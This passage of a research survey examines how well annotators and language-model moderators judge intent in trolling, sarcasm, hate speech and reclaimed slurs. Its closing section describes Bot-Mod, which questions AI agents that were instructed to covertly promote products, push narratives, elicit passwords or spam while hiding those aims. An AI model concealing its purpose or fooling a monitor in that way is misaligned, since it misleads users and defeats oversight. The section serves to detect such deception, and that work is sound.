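The fairest comparison is between intent and content labels on the same posts. In *Social Bias Frames*, Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) collected 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and extremist sites, and had three crowd workers label each one. Alpha was 0.51 for whether a post was offensive and 0.46 for whether its author seemed to intend offence. The gap is small, but workers also gave similar answers to the two questions, calling 44.8% of posts offensive and 43.4% intentionally so. Many of the posts came from forums for offensive jokes and from white-supremacist sites, where few people offend unintentionally. The two labels differed on posts such as a pun about Korean names, which the dataset marks as offensive but not meant to offend.

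Agreement was lower on memes from EXIST, a research competition on detecting sexism. Six annotators judged each of 3,984 memes, according to *Human-Centered Multimodal Fusion for Sexism Detection in Memes* (2026). Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.28 for whether a meme was sexist and about 0.19 for its author's intention. The main choice was between "direct" sexism, which expresses a sexist idea, and "judgmental" sexism, which depicts one in order to condemn it. Some of the drop may occur because annotators who disagree about whether a meme is sexist can hardly agree on which kind it is. Still, the result casts some doubt on the idea that people who repeat something hateful to condemn it make their purpose plain. Memes depend heavily on irony and shared references, so annotators may agree more about written posts.

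In a corpus of online political debates, crowd workers agreed much less about whether a reply was sarcastic than about whether it disagreed with the post before it. Five to seven workers judged each reply, and *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues* (2017) gives an alpha (a measure of agreement) of 0.23 for sarcasm and 0.68 for disagreement.

One dataset reverses the pattern, with more agreement about harmful intent (Fleiss' kappa 0.42) than about aggressive language (0.23). For *Aggressive, Repetitive, Intentional, Visible, and Imbalanced* (Ziems, Vigfusson and Morstatter, 2020), three crowd workers labelled each of 6,897 tweets. The workers were told to read the whole thread and were also shown up to 15 recent messages from the tweet's author to other people in it.

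| Source | Posts | Intent label | Content label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sap and colleagues | Single posts | Meant to offend: 0.46 | Offensive: 0.51 |
| *Human-Centered Multimodal Fusion for Sexism Detection in Memes* | Memes | Direct or judgmental: about 0.19 | Sexist: 0.28 |
| *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues* | Debate replies | Sarcastic: 0.23 | Disagrees: 0.68 |
| Ziems and colleagues | Tweets with their threads | Harmful intent: 0.42 | Aggressive: 0.23 |

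The threads may not be the only reason for the higher agreement in the last row, because the questions also differed in other ways. Ziems and colleagues had used a classifier to select tweets that looked aggressive, then asked workers whether the language "could be seen as aggressive". Workers said yes to three-quarters of them and had little basis for telling the rest apart. The definition of harmful intent gave them something to check, because it required that the target not respond "agreeably as to a joke". That probably helped them agree, but it also made the judgement depend on the target's reaction, and a stranger whose clumsy joke upsets someone gets the same reaction as a bully.

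Some of the workers were also careless. Anyone can see from a thread whether a third person has liked, shared or answered a message, yet agreement on that question was only 0.51. Workers spent a median of 61 seconds on each thread. The 0.42 agreement on intent therefore reflects both inattention and real difficulty, in unknown proportions.

### Why some trolling studies report high agreement

*Modeling Trolling in Social Media Conversations* (Mojica, 2016) reports much higher agreement. Two annotators read Reddit exchanges and judged whether a suspected troll was trolling, playing or doing neither, whether the person was hiding that intention, and how each replier interpreted it. On the 100 exchanges that both annotators labelled, Cohen's kappa was 0.79 for the poster's intention, 0.78 for whether the poster hid it and 0.80 for the repliers' interpretation.

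These annotators had practised on 200 conversations and discussed their answers, and they could discard any exchange they found unclear. They also saw the replies, at least one of which always contained "troll" or something close to it, because that was how Mojica found the exchanges. Even a mistaken accusation of trolling gives two annotators the same hint. In three-quarters of the comments that they judged malicious or playful, the poster did not hide that intent. One poster, for example, hoped that a stranger's dog would be run over by a truck. The kappa of 0.79 is good evidence that trained people agree about open trolling once someone has objected to it. A troll who passed for a sincere poster would have drawn no accusation, and so would not be in the dataset.

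*Cross-National Information Attacks* (2026), a newer Korean study, also reached high agreement. Three of its authors labelled 1,500 comments, and alpha was 0.81 for whether a comment was trolling, against 0.51 for the moral emotion in it. People who wrote the definitions presumably share an understanding of them that crowd workers lack. Alpha was 0.99 for whether a comment came from a suspected foreign state operation, because annotators could largely decide this from data such as the region where the comment was written. This is the strongest sign that evidence from outside the post can raise agreement. The labels could still be wrong, since annotators who read the same location field will agree even if the poster has disguised their location.

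The posts annotators disagree about tend to be jokes, insinuations and insults whose force depends on who is speaking. In one thread that Ziems and colleagues used for training, a crude insult looked like bullying until the annotator saw that two friends were trading insults. Context settled that case, but it helps less when annotators see the same facts and apply the category differently. In *Automatic Detection of Cyberbullying in Social Media Text* (2018), trained linguists judged whether a post was part of bullying, with kappas of 0.69 for Dutch and 0.59 for English. In the Dutch posts, one of them often treated defamation as a mere insult, or as no bullying at all. Annotators also disagree about dialect and reclaimed slurs, partly depending on their own backgrounds.

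### Asking the posters

Readers can agree about a poster's intent and still be wrong, so a few researchers have compared readers' judgments with what posters said they meant. In the sarcasm study by Oprea and Magdy, three readers judged each tweet in the test set. The majority missed 26 of the 87 tweets that the posters had meant sarcastically (30%). Of the 111 tweets that the majority called sarcastic, the posters had meant 50 sincerely (45%).

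Pairs of these outsiders agreed with a kappa of only 0.36 to 0.39, even though the researchers had recruited people of the same gender and country to limit disagreement. The published counts imply a higher kappa, about 0.51, between the outsiders' majority label and the posters, presumably because voting cancelled some individual mistakes. A majority label can therefore still have some value when agreement is low, at least when posters aren't trying to deceive anyone.

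Chang and colleagues made the comparison on a larger scale, surveying 9,174 Facebook users about comments they had written and 7,129 others about comments they had replied to. On a five-point scale, writers rated their intention to share an opinion at 3.4 on average, while repliers rated it at 3.8. Repliers also saw more requests for facts and opinions than writers reported, and chose less definite ratings. Phrases such as "in fact" were a sign that the writer meant to share a fact, but they did not make repliers more likely to see that intention. The two groups answered about different conversations, so these differences in averages don't measure how often repliers misunderstood writers.

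Chang and colleagues also used the survey to train a classifier on repliers' perceptions, then tested it on writers' stated intentions. It scored an average of 3.4% lower than a classifier trained on the stated intentions. For seeking opinions, the score was 0.68 instead of 0.72. This modest loss suggests that perceived intent is a fair substitute for stated intent when the goals are as innocent as these.

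Misreading may also create the evidence that a moderator later relies on. Among comments whose writers said they meant to share a fact, those that a classifier rated as more like opinions were followed by more uncivil threads. The researchers repeated the analysis with six human annotators and 330 comments, and found a small difference in the same direction. The study can't prove that misreading caused the incivility, but if it did, a moderator who takes an angry thread as proof of provocation will sometimes punish a person whom others misunderstood. For example, the woman on the housing list might get fifty furious replies because her neighbours mistook her question for a jibe.

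None of these surveys focused on people whose posts others had found offensive. The closest earlier work Chang and colleagues cite is a 2010 study of hostile YouTube comments, which surveyed 95 people who had started conversations and 41 who had replied. Chang and colleagues suggest that moderators might want to treat intentional and unintentional trolls differently, but they leave the research to others.

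### Why posters are imperfect witnesses

Even an honest poster may give a poor account of their intent. People answer these surveys when they already know how the conversation went, and may report the purpose they now wish they'd had. Chang and colleagues found that answers barely varied with the time since the comment. This is some evidence that fading memory didn't distort the answers, but hindsight could still have done so within the first few days. People can also have several purposes at once. The housing officer may want to rebut the resident and also enjoy embarrassing him.

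The people who answer are not typical either. Participation in the Facebook survey was voluntary, and the researchers left out conversations in which a comment was no longer public, which would exclude many that moderators had removed. Oprea and Magdy let authors choose which tweets to submit. Of the 1,236 tweets that authors called sarcastic, 777 passed the quality checks. In one check, a linguist judged whether the author's explanation made sense, so the record of stated intent depends partly on whether a reader found it believable.

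Perceived-intent datasets have a similar gap. Ziems and colleagues began with 9,803 aggressive tweets, but by the time annotators started work, 30% were unavailable because someone had removed the tweet or Twitter had locked or suspended the account. The missing tweets probably included some of the clearest cases of harmful intent.

### Whether disagreement is noise or information

Researchers traditionally assumed that each post had one correct label and that disagreement was noise, which a majority vote would remove. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism labels in Arabic, describes how researchers came to question that assumption. Aroyo and Welty argued that disagreement often reflects real ambiguity. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski studied judgments about whether one sentence follows from another, and found that disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings. Researchers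 who call themselves perspectivists want datasets to keep every annotator's answer. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of 346 papers, has a category for work that treats majority vote as "a site of discrimination". Under majority vote, a group that supplies one annotator in six is outvoted whenever it disagrees with the rest.

Annotators differ in how readily they call a tweet sexist. According to *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026), the 348 people who labelled English tweets for EXIST judged about 57 each, and the share each called sexist ranged from 10.5% to 93%. Part of the spread arises because different groups saw different tweets, but the majority label on a borderline tweet must still depend a good deal on which six people labelled it.

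*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) tested whether people who disagree about a post have simply misread it. It used posts on the border between "hateful" and "offensive" from HateXplain, a dataset in which annotators highlighted the words behind their decisions. For each pair of annotators, the study divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number at least one had highlighted. The average was 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Annotators who chose different labels had apparently noticed the same words but disagreed about how bad they were.

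But some disagreement disappears when researchers write better instructions. *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (2025) had annotators label Turkish posts as hateful, offensive or neutral, among other categories. Agreement, measured by a statistic called the intraclass correlation, was 61.2 out of 100. It rose to 91.2 with longer guidelines that included many borderline examples. The first round's disagreement may have included sincere differences of opinion, which the new guidelines overrode. For an intent rule, the easiest way to get such a rise is to tell annotators which visible signs count as proof of intent. This brings the rule close to a content rule, as when Meta looks for a statement of condemnation.

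Both camps can accept that datasets contain both errors and real variation in judgment. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) separates the two, counting sloppiness and misunderstood instructions as errors. It cites an estimate that pure error explains less than a quarter of the disagreements in two datasets of people's preferences between AI answers. That share could be quite different for trolling. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) does not assume in advance that variation is either signal or noise, which seems the sensible default until someone has checked the dataset.

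Intent is a harder case for perspectivists than offence. If four readers find a joke offensive and two do not, all six can be right about their own reactions. But if four readers say that a poster meant to start a row and two say that he did not, one group is wrong. The split is still a useful sign that the evidence is weak, and disagreement among working moderators can be a similar sign.

However, the split in a vote doesn't measure the probability that a poster is a troll. If six sensible annotators all gave the housing question its 14% chance of coming from a troll, they would all answer "sincere", and the unanimous vote would not show their doubt. Asking them how confident they are would record it.

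Some researchers now score models on how well they predict the spread of answers instead of the majority. If four of six annotators say "trolling", a model that gives trolling a 67% chance gets full marks. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition that used this kind of scoring. It included a sarcasm dataset of about 7,000 replies, each rated from 1 to 6 by its writer and by four to six observers. *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!* (2024), which introduced the dataset, explains that writers rated their replies only after finishing them all, so that the question would not prompt them to be sarcastic. Having both sets of ratings lets researchers compare stated and perceived intent for the same reply, which the Facebook survey could not do.

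### Labels that no annotator chose

In *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), Lai, Urbinati and colleagues examined whether models are unsure about the same posts that people are unsure about. They ran four small open models of roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters on four datasets in which annotators had rated hate speech, acceptability, offensiveness or violence on a scale. They measured the share of posts that received a "ghost prediction", a rating from the model that no annotator had given. They measured uncertainty by scoring how unusual each prediction was compared with the model's results on a separate set of posts.

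The models' confidence was generally lower on posts that people disagreed about, which is encouraging for schemes that send disputed posts to human reviewers. But when the models gave ratings that no annotator had chosen, the two larger models had higher confidence in them than the smaller ones. A platform that asked for human review only when a model's confidence was low would miss some of these cases. All four models are far weaker than those a large platform could use in late 2026, so the pattern may not hold for current systems.

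The number of annotators also affects how often a model chooses a rating that no annotator chose. In one dataset, about 32 annotators rated each post and together used 92% of the available ratings, which left few that only a model could choose. In the violence dataset, about six annotators per post used 35%, so a seventh might well have chosen a rating that the others didn't. Lai and colleagues also found that the models resembled some demographic groups of annotators less than others, most consistently young men from sub-Saharan Africa. They suspect that the training data is responsible. The figures were almost identical across models, which fits that explanation but could also result from the method, which reduces each annotator and model to three numbers.

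The labels in all four datasets describe content, so they don't show whether models are similarly overconfident about intent. If annotators answer a yes-or-no question about intent, a ghost prediction is possible only when they all agree. To study disputed motives, researchers would need a graded question like the one Sap and colleagues used, which let annotators answer "probably" or "probably not".

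## How language models do on posts labelled by people

Most tests give a language-model moderator a rule and a post, then compare its answer with annotators' labels, so a high score shows only that it judges posts much as the annotators did. In some tests, researchers write the posts themselves and decide the purpose of each one. This avoids annotators' mistakes, but the posts are tidier than real ones.

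### What a high score proves

A model can score well without judging the poster's intent. Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, examined a public set of 500 comments in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The slurs in the set had been replaced with coded placeholders. A rule that labelled a comment misogynistic whenever it contained a placeholder got all 500 right.

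Yadav and Bhardwaj then wrote a test to catch models that take this shortcut. It has 163 pairs of sentences. In 72 of them, one sentence uses a slur as abuse and the other repeats the slur to condemn it. A model gets credit for a pair only if it labels both sentences correctly, so one that reacts to the slur alone fails all 72. An unnamed frontier language model got all 163 pairs right, but it had helped write the test, so Yadav and Bhardwaj treat its score as an optimistic upper limit.

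Their main example also shows how a label can mislead. Its two halves translate as "She was called [slur]" and "Calling a woman [slur] is wrong", and the test labels the first as misogynistic. But someone could write the first sentence to report abuse, as the housing officer did. A model that flags it matches the label but may still be wrong about the author's intent.

Early tests on Reddit posts show why a single score is not enough. In *LLM-Mod*, Kolla, Salunkhe and colleagues (2024) tested a language model as a moderator on 744 posts from nine forums. It correctly passed 92.3% of the acceptable posts but was poor at catching those that broke a rule. A moderator that approved every post would score 100% on the first measure. Later researchers cite a 2023 study by Kumar and colleagues as evidence that language models do well on standard moderation benchmarks, but those benchmarks often combine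 several rules in one label.

### Quoting hate speech to condemn it

People who write counterspeech to answer hateful or false claims often repeat the claim first. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, gave GPT-4 single statements, some hateful and some written by experts to rebut hate. When the researchers asked whether each statement used hateful language or only mentioned it, GPT-4 wrongly classified 20% of the rebuttals as using it. When they asked whether each statement was hate speech, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 8.9% of the rebuttals.

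GPT-4 cleared some statements even though it had misread the poster's intent. Across rebuttals of hate and of misinformation, it flagged 16% of those it misread and 5% of those it read correctly. A benchmark that recorded only the final decision would therefore have missed most of the misreadings.

Gligorić and colleagues cut GPT-4's false positive rate on rebuttals of hate from 8.9% to 1.6% by telling it that mentioning hateful language does not make a statement hateful, giving it worked examples and having it reason step by step. The share of hateful statements it caught fell only from 80% to 78%.

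Some open models did far worse on HateCheck, a public set of 3,728 short test cases, 173 of which quote hate speech in order to challenge it. According to *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), Mistral got an average of 77% of these quotations wrong, Flan-T5 85% and Llama-3 94%. For *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), Wang and Song ran four newer models on the whole set in September 2026. All four had a balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and on acceptable cases, of 0.95 to 0.97. The lowest-scoring, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 quotations, or 16%. That is a much lower error rate than those of the three earlier models, but the prompts differed, and the newer models may have seen HateCheck's sentences in training because the set has been public since 2021.

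MiniMax's explanations show that it had recognised the quotations. In one case, it flagged the text for repeating a derogatory phrase "even though it is presented as a quotation". The prompt gave an instruction to look for hate speech but did not define it or make an exception for quotations. MiniMax seems to have correctly identified what the author was doing and applied a stricter rule than HateCheck's. An operator could probably prevent many of these errors by writing the exception into the prompt.

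People who write test sentences like these usually state their disapproval outright, as Meta wants its users to do. The Argentine poet did not, so these scores are weak evidence of whether a model would have left the poem up.

### Sarcasm and the choice of model

Scores on sarcasm vary widely between models. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) introduces ContentBench, a benchmark that includes posts with hard-to-spot sarcasm. By the benchmark's own labels, Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised the sarcasm in all of these posts, GPT-5 Mini in 99%, GPT-4o-mini in about 26% and GPT-5 Nano in 4.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash also had a macro-F1 of 0.99 on the benchmark's core posts, which suggests it did not get perfect recall by calling everything sarcastic.

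Using GPT-5 Nano would save an operator very little money. Labelling 50,000 posts costs $0.98 with GPT-5 Nano and $1.18 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which caught all of the hard sarcasm. GPT-5 Nano also belongs to the same family as GPT-5 Mini, so a model's family is a poor guide to how well it will do.

A weak score from a small or old model does not show that language models can't do a task. None of the models named in the tests described here is among the strongest of late 2026, and several are small or cheap versions. Stronger models would probably make fewer errors where a weaker model overlooked an answer in the text. They have less room to improve on posts as ambiguous as the housing question.

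### Reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs are harder to judge than quotations because their meaning depends on who is speaking, which the text may not reveal. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language-model systems on 300 social media posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, and their majority view determined whether the slur was classed as reclaimed or derogatory.

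The systems agreed poorly with the majority, with Cohen's kappa between -0.10 and 0.30 across all three slurs. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed, so a system that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and an OpenAI moderation model beat that, and only with longer definitions in the prompt. WildGuard was the most extreme, flagging every reclaimed post. Its developers had built it mainly to check conversations between people and chatbots, so it was a poor fit.

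The community members answered a question that began "Suppose the author is in-group", which gave them information that may not be in the post. The paper's main text does not mention giving the models the same hint, so some of the disagreement may come from missing information about the poster.

Chance and Chang also added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. The models' explanations then used many words from the definitions, such as "camaraderie" and "pride", but their decisions improved much less consistently. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 moved closer to the community's view, while Llama 3 moved further away. ShieldGemma, which outputs a probability that a post breaks the rules, improved when the researchers told it that reclaimed language was allowed. But it lowered its probabilities for derogatory posts as well as reclaimed ones, so it had mostly become more lenient.

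Definitions probably help more with counterspeech because the condemnation is in the text. The test also used old or small models. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the Llama and Gemma models had only 8 and 9 billion parameters. A current model might pick up more from emoji, slang and tone, which some of the explanations already mentioned.

### Whether models follow the rule they are given

A model might get good scores by flagging whatever seems offensive to it, regardless of the rule in the prompt. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested for this by giving models the same text under three different rules, one at a time:

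- The appearance rule bans sensitive language that is explicit, repeated, severe or dominant, but allows mild or passing mentions.
- The intention rule bans texts whose author personally expresses, endorses or encourages harmful behaviour, or presses others into it.
- The guidance rule bans practical instructions for harmful behaviour, but allows people to mention it or ask about it.

The appearance and guidance rules are content rules. The intention rule is an intent rule, but a fairly easy one, because it mostly concerns attitudes the poster expresses rather than purposes the poster hides. According to the study's labels, the question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" breaks the intention rule but not the guidance rule, because it contains no instructions.

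The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They used 20,000 online comments from the Civil Comments dataset, posts from X, OpenAI's moderation dataset and 5,000 examples from ToxicChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots. The models saw only the text and one rule.

None of these datasets had separate labels for the three rules, so the researchers generated them. GPT-4.1 scored each text from 0 to 10 on six features, without seeing the rules, and a formula turned the scores into labels. A text broke the intention rule if it met all three of these conditions:

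- harmful theme > 3
- author's support > 3
- author's support − author's distance > 2

"Distance" means how far a text's author criticises, rejects or neutrally reports what the text describes. Someone who quotes a threat to condemn it should score high on distance and pass. The researchers produced the reference label for intent by applying thresholds they chose to one model's reading of the text.

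The results for GPT-5.2 were as follows, with accuracy first and recall second.

| Dataset | Appearance rule | Intention rule | Guidance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 63%, 94% | 91%, 33% | 98%, 75% |
| Posts from X | 80%, 89% | 92%, 38% | 97%, 20% |
| OpenAI moderation data | 86%, 94% | 86%, 90% | 97%, 67% |
| ToxicChat | 90%, 96% | 69%, 73% | 63%, 65% |

On Civil Comments, GPT-5.2 was right about intention 91% of the time but caught only a third of the violations, which were rare. Under the appearance rule, it caught nearly every violation but also flagged many acceptable comments. At least one model flagged "Life is a bitch but every dog has its day", although the rule allowed mild language.

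GPT-5.2 had lower recall on the intention rule than on the appearance rule in all four datasets. But its recall on the guidance rule, which concerns content, was even lower in three of the four, so intent may not be uniquely difficult. The models struggled with rules that require more than spotting offensive words, whether those rules depended on the author's attitude or on a set of instructions.

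The two weaker models, Llama and Qwen, caught more of the intention violations in the comments and the posts from X than GPT-5.2 and Gemini did. Qwen's recall on the posts was 67%, compared with 38% for GPT-5.2. But Qwen's accuracy was only 72%, so it must have wrongly flagged far more of the acceptable posts.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the models changed their answers between rules when they should. They took texts that broke either the intention rule or the guidance rule, but not both, and counted how often a model answered correctly under both rules. GPT-5.2 did so for 29% of these texts in Civil Comments and 17% in ToxicChat, where Gemini did so for 7% and Llama for 6%. Coin flips would get both right 25% of the time. Llama, for example, flagged the question about getting away with murder under both rules, although the guidance rule explicitly allowed requests. GPT-5.2's low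 figure in Civil Comments, however, is probably due more to missed intention violations than to confusion between the rules.

The models did better at telling appearance from intention. On Civil Comments, GPT-5.2 got both answers right 74% of the time when the appearance and intention rules gave different answers for a comment, but only 46% of the time when they gave the same answer. A moderator who nearly always answered "bad language, no bad intent" would produce a similar pattern. GPT-5.2 clearly responded to the change of rule, but often by giving its usual answer for that rule.

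Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels. The formula marked one comment as breaking the intention rule, but at least one model passed it. The comment argued that Canada should not admit more Somali refugees, citing crime and poor economic results. It is hostile to Somalis, but a moderator could reasonably decide that it does not encourage anyone to do anything harmful, which a comment must do to break the rule.

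Five people with backgrounds in language technology checked 200 of the texts, many chosen because the rules gave different answers. Their majority view matched the label for 82% of texts under the appearance rule, 84% under the intention rule and 98% under the guidance rule. On intention, pairs of people agreed on only 71% of texts on average, partly because the scoring counted a disagreement whenever one person chose "uncertain" and the other did not.

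The people also had better instructions than the models. Their guidelines included worked examples and made explicit exceptions for quoting, reporting and joking without clear harmful intent. The models got a two-sentence intention rule that mentioned none of these. Zhang and colleagues kept the rules short because real policies are often vague, and they accept that clearer prompts might help. Their results are good evidence that a short intent rule is not enough for these models. They are weaker evidence about a carefully written prompt, or about current models, since OpenAI and Google have released stronger models than those tested.

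### Different motives for the same sentence

Wang and Song found that whether a model follows a rule can depend on which group a post mentions. They compared each model's answers to HateCheck sentences that exist in seven versions, identical except for the group mentioned. Hy4 Preview's miss rate was 8.3 percentage points higher for hateful sentences about women than for the same sentences about other groups. For DeepSeek Flash the gap was 4.4 points.

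The models' explanations suggest that they attributed different motives to the poster depending on the target. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of one individual, but classified the same sentence about trans people as hatred of a group. GLM-5.3-Flash treated a sentence about murdering "that woman" as exaggerated frustration, but the same sentence about "that trans person" as an explicit threat. Either reading might be defensible, but using both is inconsistent. Models' explanations do not always reflect how they reached an answer, but the decisions differed regardless.

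The models may have learned that someone angry with a woman usually has a personal quarrel with her. If so, the inference could be right on average and still give women less protection than other groups. Wang and Song did not test where the pattern came from.

Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt did not remove Hy4's gap for women, which was still 6.7 points. The change was small enough to be due to chance. The definition covers abuse aimed at people "for being a part of that group", which makes motive part of the rule, and its list of protected characteristics includes sex. DeepSeek still labelled the threat to murder a woman as personal, with the explanation that it did not target her for her membership of a group.

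The definition changed Hy4's behaviour more when it left a group out. Its list does not mention immigration status, and Hy4 missed 13 hateful sentences about immigrants that it had previously caught, on the grounds that immigrants were not listed. Hy4 evidently applied the definition literally when deciding whether a group was covered, but the definition did not stop it from guessing differently about why someone would insult a woman.

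### Prompting a model to find trolls

A prompt for detecting trolls has to describe a state of mind in words that a model can apply to a conversation. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected 182,707 public conversations on X that involved Grok, the site's built-in chatbot, and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to find those that contained trolling. Their paper, *@GROKSET*, includes the full text of the prompt.

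Their prompt begins by defining trolls as people who post to provoke a negative reaction and disrupt the conversation for their own amusement. It distinguishes them from people in a heated argument, who care about the topic and want to prove a point, even if they insult each other. Persistent questions count as trolling only if they are disingenuous and meant to wear the other person out. Under this definition, a single insult is not automatically trolling, because the poster must intend to derail the conversation.

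The prompt then gives Gemini much looser rules for choosing an answer. It must answer "yes" if the conversation is intended to provoke or annoy, or if it contains sarcasm, bad-faith questions or clear misinformation. "No" is for straightforward questions and statements without provocative or misleading elements, and "uncertain" is for ambiguous cases. Gemini also rates its confidence and the intensity of the trolling from 1 to 5, and the lowest intensity is "Mild sarcasm or slight provocation".

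These rules conflict with the definition. Suppose the woman on the waiting list writes, "Wonderful, only six more years to go." She is being sarcastic but is sincere about housing, so her post counts as trolling under the answer rules but not under the definition. The same conflict arises when someone repeats a false rumour because they believe it. If Gemini followed the answer rules exactly, it would label both conversations as trolling, and nobody could tell from the label which part of the prompt had led to it.

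Migliarini and colleagues do not report any human check of the trolling labels. Three annotators did review 366 of Grok's replies that separate software had flagged as toxic. The paper justifies using Gemini as a judge by citing earlier studies in which language models agreed well with human annotators on complex social tasks. Those studies did not test this prompt, and agreement on other tasks does not guarantee agreement on this one.

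Without reference labels, the researchers cannot calculate a false positive rate, so they don't know how often Gemini 2.0 Flash mistook a heated argument for trolling. The number of "yes" answers it gave to this prompt may be very different from the amount of trolling on X. To check the labels, people could judge a few hundred of the conversations without seeing Gemini's answers. The sample would have to include some that Gemini had not labelled as trolling, to measure how much it missed.

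Annotators might well disagree with the researchers' example of provocation. One user joked that they would like to see AI go on a three-day bender, and another asked Grok whether AI can drink. The paper calls this baiting. Grok replied that it has no body and offered to analyse cocktail recipes.

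## Experiments in which the true intent is known

Even if people checked Gemini's trolling labels, a troll who fooled them would be counted as sincere. Experiments avoid this problem when the researcher assigns the intent. For example, a researcher could tell one program to advertise a crypto wallet without seeming to, and another to join the discussion with no hidden aim. A moderator that judges the first program sincere is wrong, even if every human reader would have made the same mistake.

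### How Bot-Mod questions a poster

Al-Lawati and colleagues ran a detailed experiment of this kind for *Moderation by Interrogation*. They designed their program, Bot-Mod, for social networks such as Moltbook, where AI agents write the posts. People give these agents their instructions, which the network cannot see. After studying posts from seven Moltbook communities, the researchers settled on five intents:

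- Organic contribution: taking part in the discussion with no hidden aim.
- Subtle promotion: steering readers towards a product or service that benefits the agent.
- Narrative pushing: promoting an ideology or political view while sounding even-handed.
- Elicitation: getting others to reveal secrets such as passwords, or to do something for the agent, while sounding routine.
- Spam: posting irrelevant or repetitive material while sounding helpful.

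The researchers classify the last four intents as malicious. GPT-5 wrote instructions for agents with each intent, including instructions for the malicious agents to hide theirs. Three small open models then followed these instructions to write posts and comments.

Bot-Mod's moderator is Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Bot-Mod first gives the model the post and estimates the probability of each intent from how likely the model is to begin its answer with that label. These raw probabilities were far too extreme, so Bot-Mod flattens them. If the model is a thousand times as likely to begin with "spam" as with "organic contribution", Bot-Mod starts with odds of about 2.4 to 1 in favor of spam.

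Bot-Mod then asks the agent up to three questions. The first is an unexpected question about process, such as how the agent chose where to post. The second asks for checkable details, such as the exact links the agent has shared. In the third, Bot-Mod says it is fairly confident that the agent is serving some outside goal and invites the agent to correct it. Each question has four wordings, and Bot-Mod picks one at random so that agents can't prepare for it.

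A moderator could simply judge whether the answers sound honest. Bot-Mod instead works out how predictable each answer would be from an agent with each intent. It tells the moderator model to play, say, a covert promoter who wrote this post, and shows it the question. It then measures how probable the model finds each token (a word or part of a word) in the answer that the agent actually gave. It does the same for the other four intents, each in a fresh session, and updates its estimates with this formula:

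P_k(t) ∝ P_{k−1}(t) · exp(β[ℓ̄_k(t) − μ(t)])

- t is a candidate intent, such as spam.
- P_{k−1}(t) is the probability of that intent before answer number k, and P_k(t) is its probability afterwards. P_0(t) is the estimate from the post alone.
- ℓ̄_k(t) shows how well intent t predicts the answer. It is the average, over the answer's tokens, of the natural logarithm of each token's probability.
- μ(t) is the same average for typical answers to that kind of question. Subtracting it stops an intent from gaining merely because it predicts everyone's answers well.
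- β sets how much weight an answer gets. The researchers fitted it to training data, which gave 15.4.
- ∝ means that Bot-Mod rescales the five results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose only two intents are plausible, and Bot-Mod gives subtle promotion a 30% chance and organic contribution 70%. After subtracting μ, subtle promotion explains the agent's answer better by 0.1 per token. This multiplies the odds of subtle promotion by exp(15.4 × 0.1), or about 4.7. The odds rise from 3 to 7 to about 2 to 1, which is a probability of 67%. A second answer that favors subtle promotion by the same margin would raise the probability to 90%, and a third to just under 98%.

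Because Bot-Mod averages the evidence over tokens, a long answer counts no more than a short one. If it summed instead, an advantage of 0.1 per token over 100 tokens would multiply the odds by about 22,000. With β at 15.4, any answer counts as about 15 tokens of evidence. Bot-Mod still treats the three answers as independent, although they come from one conversation.

Bot-Mod stops questioning an agent after three questions, or earlier if it estimates a probability of at least 98% that the agent is benign or at least 98% that it is malicious. It flags the agent if the four malicious intents have a combined probability of at least 50%. It reached the 98% threshold for only about a fifth of posts and comments, and was right in about 93% of those cases, so it was somewhat overconfident.

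### What the questions added

The researchers scored Bot-Mod from 0 to 1, with 70% of the weight on telling malicious agents from benign ones and 30% on naming the right intent for the malicious agents it caught. They tested it in the seven communities it had trained on and in six new ones, including communities for art, philosophy and politics.

They also compared it with AgentXposed, a method from *Who's the Mole?* (2025). AgentXposed has a model write its own questions, based on a police interrogation technique, and flags agents whose apparent personality shifts under questioning. It was designed for agents working together on a task, where it can also monitor their use of tools, so this test may understate how well it works.

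| Method | Composite score, familiar communities | Composite score, new communities | False positive rate, familiar | False positive rate, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot-Mod | 0.736 | 0.684 | 9.1% | 7.0% |
| Bot-Mod's questions, with a model judging the answers | 0.655 | 0.661 | 14.0% | 15.4% |
| Bot-Mod's first estimate, from the post alone | 0.610 | 0.604 | 6.6% | 12.2% |
| Direct answer from the post alone | 0.601 | 0.600 | 5.5% | 9.2% |
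| Step-by-step reasoning about the post alone | 0.508 | 0.541 | 6.1% | 8.4% |
| AgentXposed | 0.500 | 0.492 | 23.9% | 25.4% |

The model did worse when it reasoned step by step about intent. In familiar communities it caught 42% of malicious agents this way, compared with 50% when it answered immediately. The prompt that helped GPT-4 recognise counterspeech also included such reasoning, but in that case the text contained the condemnation. These agents were hiding their purpose, so longer reasoning about the same words gave a small model little more evidence and may have led it to innocent explanations.

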